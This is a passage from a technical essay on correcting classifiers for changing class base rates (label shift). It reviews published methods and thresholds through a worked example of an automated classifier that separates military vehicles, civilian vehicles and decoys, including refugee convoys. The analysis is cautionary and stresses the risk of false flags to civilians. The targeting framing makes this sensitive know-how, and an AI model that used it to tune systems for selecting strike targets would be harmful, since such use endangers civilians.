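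They report the errors only in a graph, and with 100 test recordings, the estimated share of the class that made up 10 percent would have a standard error of 3 percentage points even with perfect labels. In a separate test on six two-class collections with only 10 training examples per class, direct matching also generally beat expectation-maximisation. The classifier's probabilities were probably poor with so little data, which means this result does not contradict the later studies that calibrated their classifiers. Direct matching may also be harder to apply to images than to the 50 numbers that described each vibration recording. Lipton and colleagues could not run a related method on more than about 8,000 examples, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

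Garg and colleagues compared inversion with calibrated expectation-maximisation on artificial data, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They trained on equal class sizes and drew 100 test sets with random mixes for each setting. The squared error of expectation-maximisation was 2 to 10 times lower than that of inversion, with the greatest advantage for large shifts. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of objects, so if the gain carried over to vehicles, expectation-maximisation with 1,000 objects would be about as accurate as inversion with 2,000 to 10,000.

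They also ran expectation-maximisation on the confusion matrix alone, as in the table of passes above, and the advantage disappeared. The gain therefore comes from the detail in the scores. In a further test on artificial data, they grouped the scores into bins, and the error fell as the number of bins grew. But that test used the exact probabilities, and they warn that with real classifiers, more bins could fit chance errors in the labelled data.

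In the LEIP paper, the researchers trained on roughly equal class sizes and drew 50 random mixes for each setting. In one example mix from their most extreme setting, one class makes up 44 percent and three are practically absent. The table below covers that setting, with 2,500 labelled examples on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on MNIST for calibration and for measuring the confusion matrix. It converts the paper's squared errors in the class weights into typical errors in a class's share, in percentage points. In the table, "calibration" means the method of Alexandari and colleagues, and "regularized inversion" means the method of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues.

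| Method | CIFAR-10, not calibrated | CIFAR-10, calibrated | MNIST, not calibrated | MNIST, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting assigned classes | 2.24 | | 1.10 | |
| Regularized inversion | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 1.19 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| LEIP | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Calibration matters more than the choice between LEIP and expectation-maximisation. Without it, regularized inversion is the best of the four methods on both collections.

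The ranking also depends on how the training shares are calculated. Class weights are the estimated shares divided by the training shares, which the researchers took from the classifier's average scores on the labelled examples. When they counted the labels instead, the error of uncalibrated expectation-maximisation on MNIST fell from 0.55 to 0.17 points, well below that of regularized inversion. But Sipka and colleagues found that average scores usually gave better corrections than counts for classifiers trained on very uneven classes. The method that works best on one kind of training data may therefore not work best on another.

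When the mix had hardly changed, simple counting could be the best method. In the mildest setting on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled examples, its typical error was 0.38 points, compared with 0.46 for LEIP, 0.63 for expectation-maximisation and 0.67 for regularized inversion, all three after calibration. Sipka and colleagues found that when there were few unlabelled objects, expectation-maximisation worked slightly better than their restricted search, but they advise against estimating base rates at all when there are extremely few.

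### Whether better estimates improve the classifier

Although LEIP gave the best estimates, the researchers conclude that current ways of adapting a classifier to new base rates are "not consistently effective". Correcting the scores with estimated base rates raised accuracy slightly in the most extreme setting and made no significant difference in milder ones. In the extreme setting, the correction also markedly lowered average recall over the classes. The researchers also advise against retraining with weighted examples, the correction that Lipton and colleagues used, because other research has found that the weights lose their effect as a deep network continues to train.

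Recall could have fallen even if the corrected probabilities were right. When a class becomes rare, choosing the most probable class for each object assigns fewer objects to it. This reduces the total number of errors but misses a larger share of the rare class. The experiment measured accuracy, precision and recall, but not whether the corrected probabilities matched observed frequencies.

Sipka and colleagues had more success with estimated base rates. They gained 3.4 points in identifying plants by using calibrated expectation-maximisation on only 2,072 test images, although there were 10,000 species. Their study and the LEIP paper used different data and classifiers and had shifts of different sizes, so the results do not show how much an estimated mix would help in recognising vehicles.

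### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments tested whether the methods work for a rare class of real objects. Garg and colleagues included a class at 1 percent, but only in artificial data where they gave the method the exact probabilities. The random mixes in the LEIP tests contained rare classes, but the paper averages the errors over all ten. An average error of half a point matters much more for a class at 2 percent than for one at 44 percent. If the estimated military share in the district were 1.5 percent, the corrected chance that a flagged object is military would be 34 percent instead of 41, and if it were 2.5 percent, the chance would be 47 percent.

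The images in these tests mainly showed digits, everyday objects, places and plants. No test used radar or camera images of military vehicles, and none included decoys, which are designed to be mistaken for real vehicles and would therefore make two columns of the confusion matrix similar.

All the methods also assume that the objects in the sample are independent draws from the new mix. This can fail because military vehicles often travel in columns and a drone may photograph the same parked truck many times. If 1,000 detections in the district were 100 objects seen ten times each, and the classifier's output for each object never changed, the standard error of the military share would be 2.4 points, but the usual formula would give 0.8 because it counts detections rather than objects.

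## Following base rates that change during an operation

The methods above estimate one mix from one batch of objects. During an operation, objects reach the classifier one at a time, the mix can change between them, and nobody supplies the true class of one object before the next arrives. Researchers call this online label shift. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with flu and hay fever, which have similar symptoms all year, though which of them is more common depends on the season. The likelihoods must still stay the same.

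### A sliding window and a convoy

The simplest method, the window method, estimates the mix from only the most recent objects. Inverting the confusion matrix, as in the previous section, gives an estimate for each object. A flagged object, for example, counts as 112 percent military, −5 percent civilian and −7 percent decoy. The window method averages these estimates over, say, the last 200 objects and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

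Suppose the classifier has been working over the assembly area described earlier, where 70 percent of the objects are military vehicles, 20 percent civilian vehicles and 10 percent decoys. A convoy of displaced civilians then drives in, and from then on the sensor records only their vehicles. The classifier flags 2 percent of them as military. The table shows what the correction gives for a flagged vehicle in the convoy, ignoring chance variation.

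| Convoy vehicles so far | Estimated military share | Corrected probability that a flagged vehicle is military |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 98% |
| 50 | 52.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 35% | 95% |
| 150 | 17.5% | 89% |
| 190 | 3.5% | 62% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |

The estimated military share falls steadily, but the probability that a flagged vehicle is military stays above 90 percent for the first 147 vehicles and drops below 50 percent only after 194. A flag is 45 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one, so the probability stays high even when the estimated military share is small. The classifier would flag about four of the 200 vehicles, about three of them while the display still showed more than 90 percent. For the first 155 vehicles, the correction gives a higher figure than the uncorrected 88 percent, so it is worse than no correction.

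The refugee convoy that Haun met in Kosovo reportedly had 50 vehicles. A convoy that size would pass through the area before the window had moved the probability by more than about one point. At one vehicle every six seconds, the window would take 20 minutes to fill.

An estimate from a shorter window follows changes faster but is noisier. The table gives the standard error of the estimated military share for three window lengths, in the assembly area and in the district from the worked example, where the true share is 2 percent.

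| Window | Convoy vehicles before the probability falls below 50% | Standard error, assembly area | Standard error, district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 objects | 49 | 8.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 objects | 194 | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 objects | 969 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

With a window of 50, the typical chance error in the district is larger than the share itself. No single window length suits both places, and whoever sets it must do so before knowing how fast the mix will change.

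An exponential average gives every past object some weight and reduces that weight a little with each new arrival. An average with the same chance error as a 200-object window would need about 345 convoy vehicles to bring the probability below 50 percent, because the old objects still count.

Wu and colleagues tested windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 objects. On small photographs (CIFAR-10), they switched between a mix with 55 percent dogs and one with 55 percent cats. When the mix switched every 10,000 images, a window of 1,000 gave 7.8 percent errors, compared with 11.6 percent for the uncorrected classifier. When it switched every 100 images, a window of 100 gave 12.2 percent, worse than no correction. They also classified computer science papers into 23 subjects in order of submission, and the mix of subjects had changed naturally over the years. The window of 100 raised the error from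 27.2 to 30.1 percent, probably because 100 papers include only about four per subject, while the longer windows lowered it to about 26 percent.

### Learning a correction without labels

Wu and colleagues also showed that engineers can estimate the error rate of any correction without labels from the operation. Under label shift, a correction's error rate for each class stays the same whatever the mix, so engineers can measure it once on labelled test data. The overall error rate is the average of these class rates, weighted by the current base rates. The classifier from the previous section assigns the wrong class to 10 percent of military vehicles, 7 percent of civilian vehicles and 20 percent of decoys. Its error rate is therefore 8.1 percent in the district and 10.4 percent in the assembly area. The result is still right on average when the single-object estimates of the mix replace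 the true base rates.

This makes it possible to use online gradient descent, a standard method for learning from a stream of data. For each new object, the method:

1. estimates the mix from that one object;
2. calculates how the estimated error rate would change if the assumed base rate of each class were slightly higher or lower;
3. moves the assumed base rates a small step in the direction that reduces the error;
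4. adjusts the result so that no share is negative and the shares add up to one.

On the sorted papers, this gave an error rate of 25.5 percent, slightly lower than any of the windows. On the photographs, it matched or beat the best single correction in nearly every pattern of change. A window of suitable length sometimes did much better, but one of poorly chosen length did worse.

### What a regret bound promises

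These methods have a mathematical guarantee about regret, the difference between a method's error rate and that of a comparison method chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. Wu and colleagues compare against the best single correction, applied unchanged throughout. They prove that the average regret of gradient descent over *T* objects is at most *L* × √(2 ÷ *T*), where *L* measures how sharply the estimated error can change with the assumed base rates. Quadrupling the number of objects therefore halves the bound.

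If *L* were 1, the bound for 10,000 objects would be 1.4 percentage points, or about 141 extra errors. The bound doesn't limit where those errors fall, so all of them could be in one convoy. Wrongly calling all four flagged vehicles in the convoy military would add only 0.04 points to the average error over 10,000 objects, so a method could make all four errors and still satisfy the bound.

The best single correction may also be a poor standard of comparison. If the assembly area and the convoy each supply half of the objects, the best single correction for a calibrated classifier uses the average mix, which is 35 percent military, 60 percent civilian and 5 percent decoys. It assigns every flagged convoy vehicle a 95 percent probability of being military, and a method with zero regret could do the same.

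The guarantee also covers only the class assigned to each object, not the probabilities on the display, and it counts a bus taken for a military vehicle the same as a military vehicle taken for a bus. It assumes that the error rate is a convex function of the assumed base rates, so that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest point. Wu and colleagues found this to be approximately true in their experiments but did not prove it.

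### ATLAS

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, object that a single fixed model can hardly do well throughout a changing sequence, and that the convexity assumption is unrealistic. They instead evaluate their method, ATLAS, by its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best model at each moment. In the convoy example, that best model would switch to the right correction as soon as the first civilian car arrived.

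ATLAS changes the classifier itself instead of reweighting its scores. In each round it estimates the current mix from a few unlabelled objects, using the original classifier and its confusion matrix. It then measures the current classifier's loss on stored, labelled training examples, weights each class's loss by the class's estimated share, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the total. The best step size depends on how quickly the mix changes, which is unknown, so ATLAS runs several copies with different step sizes, each twice as large as the one before. It combines the copies, giving more weight to those with lower estimated losses so far. For 10,000 rounds it needs only nine copies.

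The bound on dynamic regret depends on the total drift, which is the sum of the sizes of all changes in the class shares. The arrival of the convoy adds 0.7 for military vehicles, 0.8 for civilian vehicles and 0.1 for decoys, for a total of 1.6. Up to a constant factor, the average excess error is at most the cube root of the ratio of total drift to the number of rounds. If the convoy were the only change, the bound would halve when the number of rounds grew eightfold. If changes of this size kept coming at the same pace, the bound would not shrink, because the drift would grow as fast as the number of rounds.

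Bai and colleagues tested ATLAS on artificial data, six standard datasets and mobile phone recordings of how people were travelling. On satellite images whose mix of classes switched quickly and at random, the error was 14.1 percent for the unadapted classifier, 10.5 percent with a sliding window and 7.0 percent with ATLAS. On artificial data whose mix changed slowly, averaging all past estimates had a lower error than ATLAS, 4.7 percent against 5.4 percent.

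Bai and colleagues also built a version that uses patterns in earlier data, such as regular alternation, which could suit traffic that differs between day and night. When the artificial mix alternated regularly, this version lowered the error from 4.3 to about 3.4 percent. If the pattern is wrong, the method still has the original bound. Both guarantees hold only in expectation, that is, on average over many possible runs. Bai and colleagues leave a guarantee that would hold with high probability in a single run to future work.

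### Online regression

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, track the mix with one algorithm, then separately correct the original classifier's scores with the usual formula. The classifier can be of any type. They treat tracking the mix as a regression problem, in which the algorithm estimates a changing quantity from noisy readings. Each reading is again an estimate from a single object, but calculated from the classifier's full scores.

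The algorithm keeps averages over windows of different lengths and gives more weight to those that have better predicted recent readings. In effect, it uses long averages while the mix is steady and shorter ones after it changes, so no one has to choose a window. Its regret bound grows with total drift in the same way as the bound for ATLAS, and it needs no convexity assumption about the classifier. The bound gets worse if the classifier confuses two classes, as it may with decoys and real vehicles.

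Baby and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee substantially lower regret in the worst case. Better software cannot remove the delay after an abrupt change, because the first few objects from a new mix could also have come from the old one.

In the main tests, 10 unlabelled objects arrived in each of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the error rates in percent on CIFAR-10 for two patterns of change in the base rates.

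| Method | Random switching | Smooth wave |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 16 |
| Best single correction | 12 | 11 |
| Gradient descent (Wu and colleagues) | 16 | 13 |
| Sliding window | 11 | 11 |
| ATLAS | 13 | 13 |
| Online regression | 10 | 11 |
| Correction with the true mix | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Online regression had the lowest error under random switching, but only by a small margin, and it matched the window when the mix changed smoothly. Even the best method made nearly twice as many errors as the same classifier given the true mix. ATLAS does worse than the window here but better in the tests by Bai and colleagues. One likely reason is that Baby and colleagues deliberately set aside fewer labelled examples for adapting the model, and they found that the other methods improved with more. Labelled examples of military vehicles and decoys under field conditions are scarce, so their setting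 is probably more relevant.

### Online expectation-maximisation

Hu and Barria's November 2025 paper includes an online version of their estimator, online-FMAPLS. The original corrects the scores of all objects again on every pass. The online version corrects each new object's scores with the current estimate, updates the estimate with the result and then discards the object. The computing time per object therefore doesn't grow with the length of the stream, which suits small devices.

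A constant, *c*, sets how fast the estimate changes. It acts roughly like the number of earlier objects, with the old mix, to which each new object is added, so a large *c* means small steps and slow adaptation. A small *c* makes the estimate move faster, but it also makes an approximation in the method less accurate, and the estimate can gradually drift away from the true mix. This is the same trade-off as with the window, except that a small *c* adds systematic error as well as noise.

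On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the estimate settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 objects. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, it took 10,000 to 11,000. On the most uneven ImageNet mix, the online version did worse than the original. Its error in the estimated mix (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) was 0.224, compared with 0.180, and its accuracy was 52.2 percent, compared with 52.8. On CIFAR-100 with only mildly uneven training data, the online version estimated the mix less accurately than simple inversion of the confusion matrix did (0.082 against 0.069).

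The mix was drawn once for each of the 100 trials per setting and then stayed fixed. The tests therefore measure how fast the method finds an unknown mix when it starts from equal shares, but not how well it follows a changing mix. Three classes may need far fewer objects than 100, but the convoy would start from a worse estimate, one that strongly favours the wrong class.

### Few objects, or one object many times

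These experiments use a steady stream of thousands of independent images, but a sensor over a thinly populated area might record 30 different vehicles a day, so a window of 200 would cover almost a week. Bai and colleagues found that their method did worse with one object per round than with 10 or 100. Using past patterns helped most in the one-object rounds, where it lowered the error from 6.0 to 5.1 percent when the artificial mix alternated regularly. But this depends on having seen a similar mix before, and the data contain no precedent for the first time civilians flee a town.

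When a drone films the same vehicles repeatedly, the repeated detections make an estimate of the base rates look more precise than it is. The regression bound in Baby and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes the errors in successive readings are independent.

In the extreme case, a drone hovers over one civilian car that the classifier wrongly flags as military. After 200 frames, the window contains only flags, and the estimated military share is 112 percent, which the software would cut to 100. The correction then gives the car a 100 percent chance of being military, because the same mistake is used both as evidence about the car and to set the base rate. The next vehicle would get almost the same probability, whatever it looked like.

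Counting each vehicle once would avoid this, but it requires software that recognises the same vehicle in successive frames and after it has been out of view.

### Sensors pointed at suspected positions

The running estimate describes the objects the sensor has recorded. If operators point the sensor mainly at suspected military positions, the estimate may be right for those positions and much too high for a road nearby.

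Suppose three quarters of the recent objects come from the forest in the earlier table of populations, where 10 percent are military, and one quarter from the market town, where 0.5 percent are. The running estimate of the military share is then 7.6 percent. If the other shares are averaged with the same weights, a flagged object in the town appears to have a 62 percent chance of being military, but the true chance is 18 percent. If operators use the estimate to decide where to look next, they will spend more time over the forest, and the estimate will rise further even if no vehicle has moved.

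Keeping a separate estimate for each place would remove this error, but it would divide the same objects among several windows, so each window would take longer to fill.

### Errors that return through the estimate

The risk of a feedback loop is greatest when software estimates the base rates from its own corrected decisions. Suppose a civilian car has scores of 0.25 for military vehicle, 0.70 for civilian vehicle and 0.05 for decoy. Correcting for the base rates of the assembly area changes these to 0.55, 0.44 and 0.02, so the software classifies the car as military. If it then adds the car to its count of military vehicles, its estimate of their base rate stays high, and it misclassifies the next similar car too.

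*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* describes this as a feedback loop that can make the estimate diverge, and adds two safeguards to its two-class algorithm. The first is a separate count of recent objects whose image is more likely for the rare class than for the common one. This count breaks the loop because it does not depend on the current estimate. The second is a cap on how much the estimate can change with each object. The paper proves that the estimate then ends up close to the true base rate if the true rate stays constant and the likelihoods are accurate.

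Both safeguards have problems. The count includes false alarms, so with 2 percent military vehicles and the flag rates of 90 and 2 percent, it would come to 3.8 percent even if the likelihoods were perfect. The cap slows correct changes as well as wrong ones. If it allowed 0.1 points per object, the estimate would need at least 700 convoy vehicles to fall from 70 percent to zero.

Another theorem in the paper covers base rates that change by a small amount at each step, and bounds the tracking error by a multiple of the square root of that amount. The convoy changes the military share by 0.7 in one step. The square root of 0.7 is 0.84, so even without the multiplier the bound barely constrains a quantity that must lie between zero and one.

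The methods of Wu et al., Bai et al. and Baby et al. avoid this loop by always estimating the mix from the original classifier's uncorrected outputs. But Hu and Barria's online method uses the current estimate to correct the classifier's output for each new object, as expectation-maximisation requires.

An estimate that avoids the loop can still be wrong if the confusion matrix is wrong. Suppose half of the vehicles in a civilian convoy are tractors, and the classifier flags 21 percent of tractors and 1 percent of other civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example. It then flags 11 percent of the convoy. If it assigns another 5 percent to the decoy class, the equations give a military share of 10 percent, even when the window contains only the convoy. A flagged vehicle then gets an estimated 84 percent chance of being military. This error lasts as long as the tractors keep coming, unlike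 the delay after an abrupt change, which ends when the window has filled.

True labels for some of the objects would reveal it. Baby and colleagues also develop methods for when the true class of every object becomes known after each decision. In an operation, labels would come mainly from vehicles that someone had stopped, inspected or attacked, which are not a random sample of the vehicles that passed.

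### Strikes and flight

The published regret bounds compare a method with a better one on the same sequence of objects. That makes sense for photographs, which arrive in the same order whatever the classifier does. In an operation, a decision based on the classifier can change which objects come next. An attack destroys some vehicles and drives others away, and civilians leave or gather in places they believe to be safer. If another correction had led to other decisions, the later objects would have been different too, so the bound no longer measures how much better one could have done.

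The direction of the change is hard to predict. If 600 of the 900 civilian vehicles leave the district, the military share rises from 2 to 5 percent. If the military vehicles leave first, the share falls to zero and every later flag is a false alarm. In both cases the window still includes vehicles that have left.

Attacks can also change the classifier's recall without changing how the surviving vehicles look. Of the 700 military vehicles in the assembly area, the classifier flags 630 and misses 70. If half of the flagged vehicles and none of the missed ones are destroyed, 385 remain, of which it would flag 315 again. Its recall has fallen from 90 to 82 percent because the attacks removed only vehicles that it recognised. The confusion matrix from the original test no longer fits, so estimates based on it don't either. Wrecks cause another error if the sensor still records them, since a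 burnt-out vehicle may look unlike anything in the training data.

### An opponent who alters the mix

An opponent can change the estimate by changing which objects a sensor records. The bounds in Baby and colleagues still hold for any change in the proportions, as long as each class keeps its appearance, and the estimate follows a deliberate change as accurately as a natural one of the same size. But the bound grows with the total drift, so the guarantee weakens each time the mix changes. The guarantee does not cover new kinds of decoys, because they also change the likelihoods.

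Limiting how fast the estimate can change reduces the effect of a short burst of unusual objects, but the software cannot distinguish such a burst from a convoy of refugees. A strict limit that guards against manipulation therefore also delays the adjustment when civilians arrive unexpectedly. Civilians bear most of the risk from an outdated estimate, whoever caused the change, because a military share that is still too high raises the displayed probability that each flagged civilian vehicle is military.

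## Setting and testing a threshold across base rates

Testers usually set a threshold, and the software flags every object whose "military vehicle" score is above it. They choose the threshold on test data, so it reflects the mix of objects in the test. Under label shift, a fixed threshold keeps its recall and false-alarm rate, but its precision changes. A running estimate of the base rates can reveal the change, but someone still has to decide how much precision is enough and check whether the classifier can reach it.

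### The lowest base rate at which a precision holds

With only military and civilian vehicles, precision depends on the recall *r*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the military base rate *b*:

precision = *r* × *b* ÷ [*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

Setting precision to a required value *P* and solving for *b* gives the lowest base rate at which the classifier meets the requirement:

lowest *b* = *P* × *f* ÷ [*P* × *f* + (1 − *P*) × *r*]

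For 90 percent recall, a 2 percent false-alarm rate and a required precision of 95 percent, the lowest base rate is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.045), or about 30 percent. If military vehicles make up a smaller share than that, more than one flag in 20 is wrong. The table gives the lowest base rate for other requirements, always with 90 percent recall.

| False-alarm rate | 50% precision | 80% precision | 95% precision | 99% precision |
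|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 30% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

At a base rate of 2 percent, the same equation gives the highest false-alarm rate that still allows 95 percent precision. It is 0.9 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.1 percent. The classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall to a twentieth of its present value with no loss of recall.

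Decoys make the requirement harder to meet. In the district from the worked example, the classifier correctly flags 18 military vehicles, so 95 percent precision allows less than one wrong flag. It also flags 8 decoys, so its precision would be only 69 percent even if it never flagged a civilian vehicle.

### What one score means at different base rates

The table shows how the meaning of a score changes for a two-class classifier calibrated on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles.

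| Military base rate in use | Chance that an object scored 0.95 is military | Score needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | 0.891 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.950 |
| 30% | 89% | 0.978 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.994 |
| 2% | 28% | 0.9989 |
| 0.5% | 9% | 0.9997 |

At low base rates, the threshold moves into a range where small errors in the score matter a great deal. Suppose the classifier gives an object a score of 0.9989 when the correct figure for training conditions is 0.997. At a base rate of 2 percent, the object then has an 87 percent chance of being military, not the 95 percent implied by its score. To detect the error, testers would have to distinguish a rate of three wrong classifications per 1,000 from a rate of about one.

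Precision is an average over all flagged objects, so at 95 percent precision some of them can have a much lower chance of being military. If 80 of 100 flagged objects have a 99 percent chance and the 20 nearest the threshold have a 79 percent chance, precision is 95 percent. Testers who want every flagged object to meet the 95 percent standard have to apply it to each object's corrected probability.

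### How many objects a test needs

At a base rate of 2 percent, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than 0.097 percent for 95 percent precision. If the true rate is exactly at that limit, the chance that *n* civilian vehicles produce no false flag is (1 − 0.00097)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,100 vehicles. Testers who see no false flag among 3,100 vehicles can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit. Dividing 3 by the rate, written as a decimal, gives approximately the same number of vehicles. Testers who see one false flag need about 4,900 vehicles for the same confidence.

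A good classifier can easily fail a test that allows no false flags among 3,100 vehicles. If its true false-alarm rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of passing.

The test must be larger when decoys are present. If testers split the district's allowance for wrong flags equally between civilian vehicles and decoys, they need about 5,700 civilian vehicles and 500 decoys, with none wrongly flagged, to show that each rate is within its limit.

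These numbers assume that the test vehicles are independent draws from the civilian traffic in the area of use. Three thousand pictures of 100 cars are much weaker evidence. A large test can also contain few examples of the type that causes false alarms. If 5 percent of 3,000 civilian vehicles are tractors, a test without errors shows only that the classifier flags fewer than about 2 percent of tractors. In a district where 40 percent of the civilian vehicles are tractors, the false-alarm rate could then be as high as 0.8 percent, about eight times the limit.

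Recall needs to be tested separately, which is difficult for rare classes. One team in the medical competition reported by Jaspers and colleagues set aside a fifth of the public training images for validation. Its reported rates correspond to finding 21 of 32 abnormal images, a recall of 66 percent with a standard error of 8 points. To raise recall to 90 percent, the team had to lower its threshold to 0.0078, at which only 9 percent of the flagged images were abnormal. That threshold depends on the few hardest of the 32 images, so it could change a lot with a different sample.

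### Choosing by cost, by false-alarm rate or by worst case

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from the costs of the two errors. The software should flag an object if the expected cost of flagging it is no higher than the expected cost of leaving it unflagged. If correct decisions cost nothing, this gives:

threshold = cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

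The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If wrongly flagging a civilian vehicle is 19 times as bad as missing a military one, the threshold is 0.95. The best decision can go against the more probable class, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

This threshold applies to the corrected probability, so it stays the same when the base rates change. Applying it to uncorrected scores changes the relative weight of the two errors. At a base rate of 2 percent, the odds that an object is military are 49 times lower than the balanced classifier's scores imply. Keeping the threshold at 0.95 on those scores then treats a missed military vehicle as 2.6 times as bad as a flagged civilian one, although the testers considered flagging a civilian vehicle the worse error.

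How well the formula protects civilians depends on the chosen costs. Someone who considers a missed missile launcher ten times as bad as a false flag would get a threshold of 9 percent. Elkan points out that costs need not be money, but the formula still requires measuring harm to civilians and missed vehicles on a single scale. Whether the law allows such a trade-off in cases of doubt is a separate question.

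Testers can fix the false-alarm rate instead of assigning a weight to each kind of error. They raise the threshold until the classifier flags only, say, 2 percent of civilian test vehicles, and under label shift that rate stays the same in any mix. This limits the risk to each passing civilian vehicle, but not the share of flags that are wrong or the number of false flags. If the number of civilian vehicles in the district increases from 900 to 2,700, false flags rise from 18 to 54.

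The third approach is to state a range of base rates and set the threshold for the worst case. Drummond and Holte (2005) describe a similar practice, in which researchers who are unsure how a classifier will be used evaluate it over a range of possible costs. For precision, the worst case with two classes is the lowest military share. If that share could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, an object needs a balanced score of 0.9995 to have a 95 percent chance of being military at the lower end. If the share is 5 percent, an object at that threshold has a 99 percent chance of being military, so the software misses some vehicles that would have met the 95 percent standard.

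If the range includes zero, no threshold can guarantee any precision, because every flag might be false.

### From a range of base rates to a range of probabilities

With two classes, the posterior rises with the military base rate, so the lowest and highest base rates in the range give the lowest and highest posteriors. With three classes, the posterior is lowest when the military share is at its lowest and the class that the classifier confuses most with military vehicles, here decoys, has its largest possible share.

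Suppose the district's military share is between 1 and 3 percent, its decoy share is between 4 and 16 percent, and the rest are civilian vehicles. The chance that a flagged object is military then ranges from 22 percent (with 1 percent military vehicles and 16 percent decoys) to 54 percent (with 3 percent military vehicles and 4 percent decoys). If the rate at which the classifier flags civilian vehicles is also uncertain, between 1 and 3 percent, the range widens to between 18 and 67 percent. This range is cautious, since the extremes are unlikely to occur together.

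Estimates from small samples give even wider ranges. If the estimated military share from 200 unlabelled objects is 2 percent, the usual 95 percent interval runs from zero to about 5.3 percent. Over that interval, with the other classes in their usual proportions, the chance that a flagged object is military ranges from zero to 66 percent.

Such an interval covers only chance errors, not the delay after the mix changes or the effect of poor calibration. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* includes a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. Underconfident scores harmed the estimated base rates most, but the estimates were still far closer to the true mix than the uncorrected base rates were.

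### Declining to classify

A classifier can have a third output, "undecided", for objects that the evidence does not settle. A cautious rule is to call an object military only if the lower end of its probability range is above the threshold, and undecided if the threshold falls within the range. In the district, with a 95 percent threshold, this rule would class none of the 44 flagged objects as military, because even the upper end of the range is far below 95 percent. In the assembly area, where 70 percent of the objects are military vehicles, a flagged object has a 98 percent chance of being military, so the same rule could class it as military if the base rates were known precisely.

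The software should also decline when the correction has no sound basis, for example when it has no recent estimate of the base rates, the image is unlike anything in the training data, or the share of flagged objects is impossible under label shift. Declining helps only if undecided objects are not then treated as targets by default.

Podkopaev and Ramdas study a related approach called conformal prediction, which gives each object a set of possible classes instead of one. The method uses labelled calibration objects to measure how far down the classifier's ranking the true class falls, then makes each new set large enough to contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. A set containing both "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle" is a reason to decline to classify the object.

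Label shift can make uncorrected prediction sets contain the true class less often than guaranteed. This happened when Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10, 60 and 30 percent to 30, 20 and 50 percent. Weighting each calibration object by its class weight restored the guaranteed rate. In a test on wine quality data, estimated weights did slightly worse than the true ones.

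The guarantee is also only an average over all objects. In a column of 97 military and 3 civilian vehicles, software that always answered "military" would be right 97 percent of the time and meet a 95 percent guarantee, yet get every civilian vehicle wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider a version that calibrates each class separately. Its guarantee holds for civilian vehicles whatever their share, as long as they look as they did in calibration, but the sets may be larger and the software would decline more often.

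### Experiments with thresholds that moved

The best evidence on thresholds comes from medicine. Godau and colleagues found that tuned thresholds did not carry over when only the class proportions changed, which isolates the effect of label shift. They corrected for the shift using known base rates. The follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), instead estimated the new base rates from data without extra labels. It reports that the estimates were accurate and that its experiments indicate better decisions than under current practice.

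*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) compares an average guarantee with separate guarantees for each class. The researchers set thresholds for eleven language models that make accept-or-reject decisions, aiming for at most 5 percent disagreement among the decisions that pass the threshold. They then varied the share of "reject" cases from 5 to 50 percent without changing the thresholds. With thresholds set for the average, the worst model exceeded the limit at every share, with disagreement between 5.7 and 9.5 percent. With separate control for each class, the worst model stayed between 2.7 and 3.9 percent. These results strongly support setting limits by class, but the change of mix was simulated, and the limit applied to disagreement rather than to the precision of a single class.

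A threshold can also become too strict. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital alert system that almost never triggered on another group of patients at its threshold of 0.72. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.078. The paper attributes the failure to the threshold alone, because the model still ranked patients well and its probabilities were calibrated.

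When a threshold performs differently in deployment, label shift is often not the main cause. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography software in the UK (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They set its threshold using data from 2016, then ran it in 2023 at two screening services without letting it affect care. After about two weeks, the software would have called back 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for further tests, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. They raised the threshold, which lowered the software's rates to 6.7 and 10 percent.

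A change in the base rate cannot explain this, because screening found cancer in 0.8 percent of women in both periods. At the error rates measured on the older data, a callback rate of 11.3 percent would require about 6 percent of the women to have cancer. The appearance of the images is a more likely cause, since the callback rate in the older data was already 10.9 percent on one manufacturer's newer machines and 6.3 percent on its older ones. The software ranked cancers above normal images about as well as before, so the main problem was where the threshold lay.

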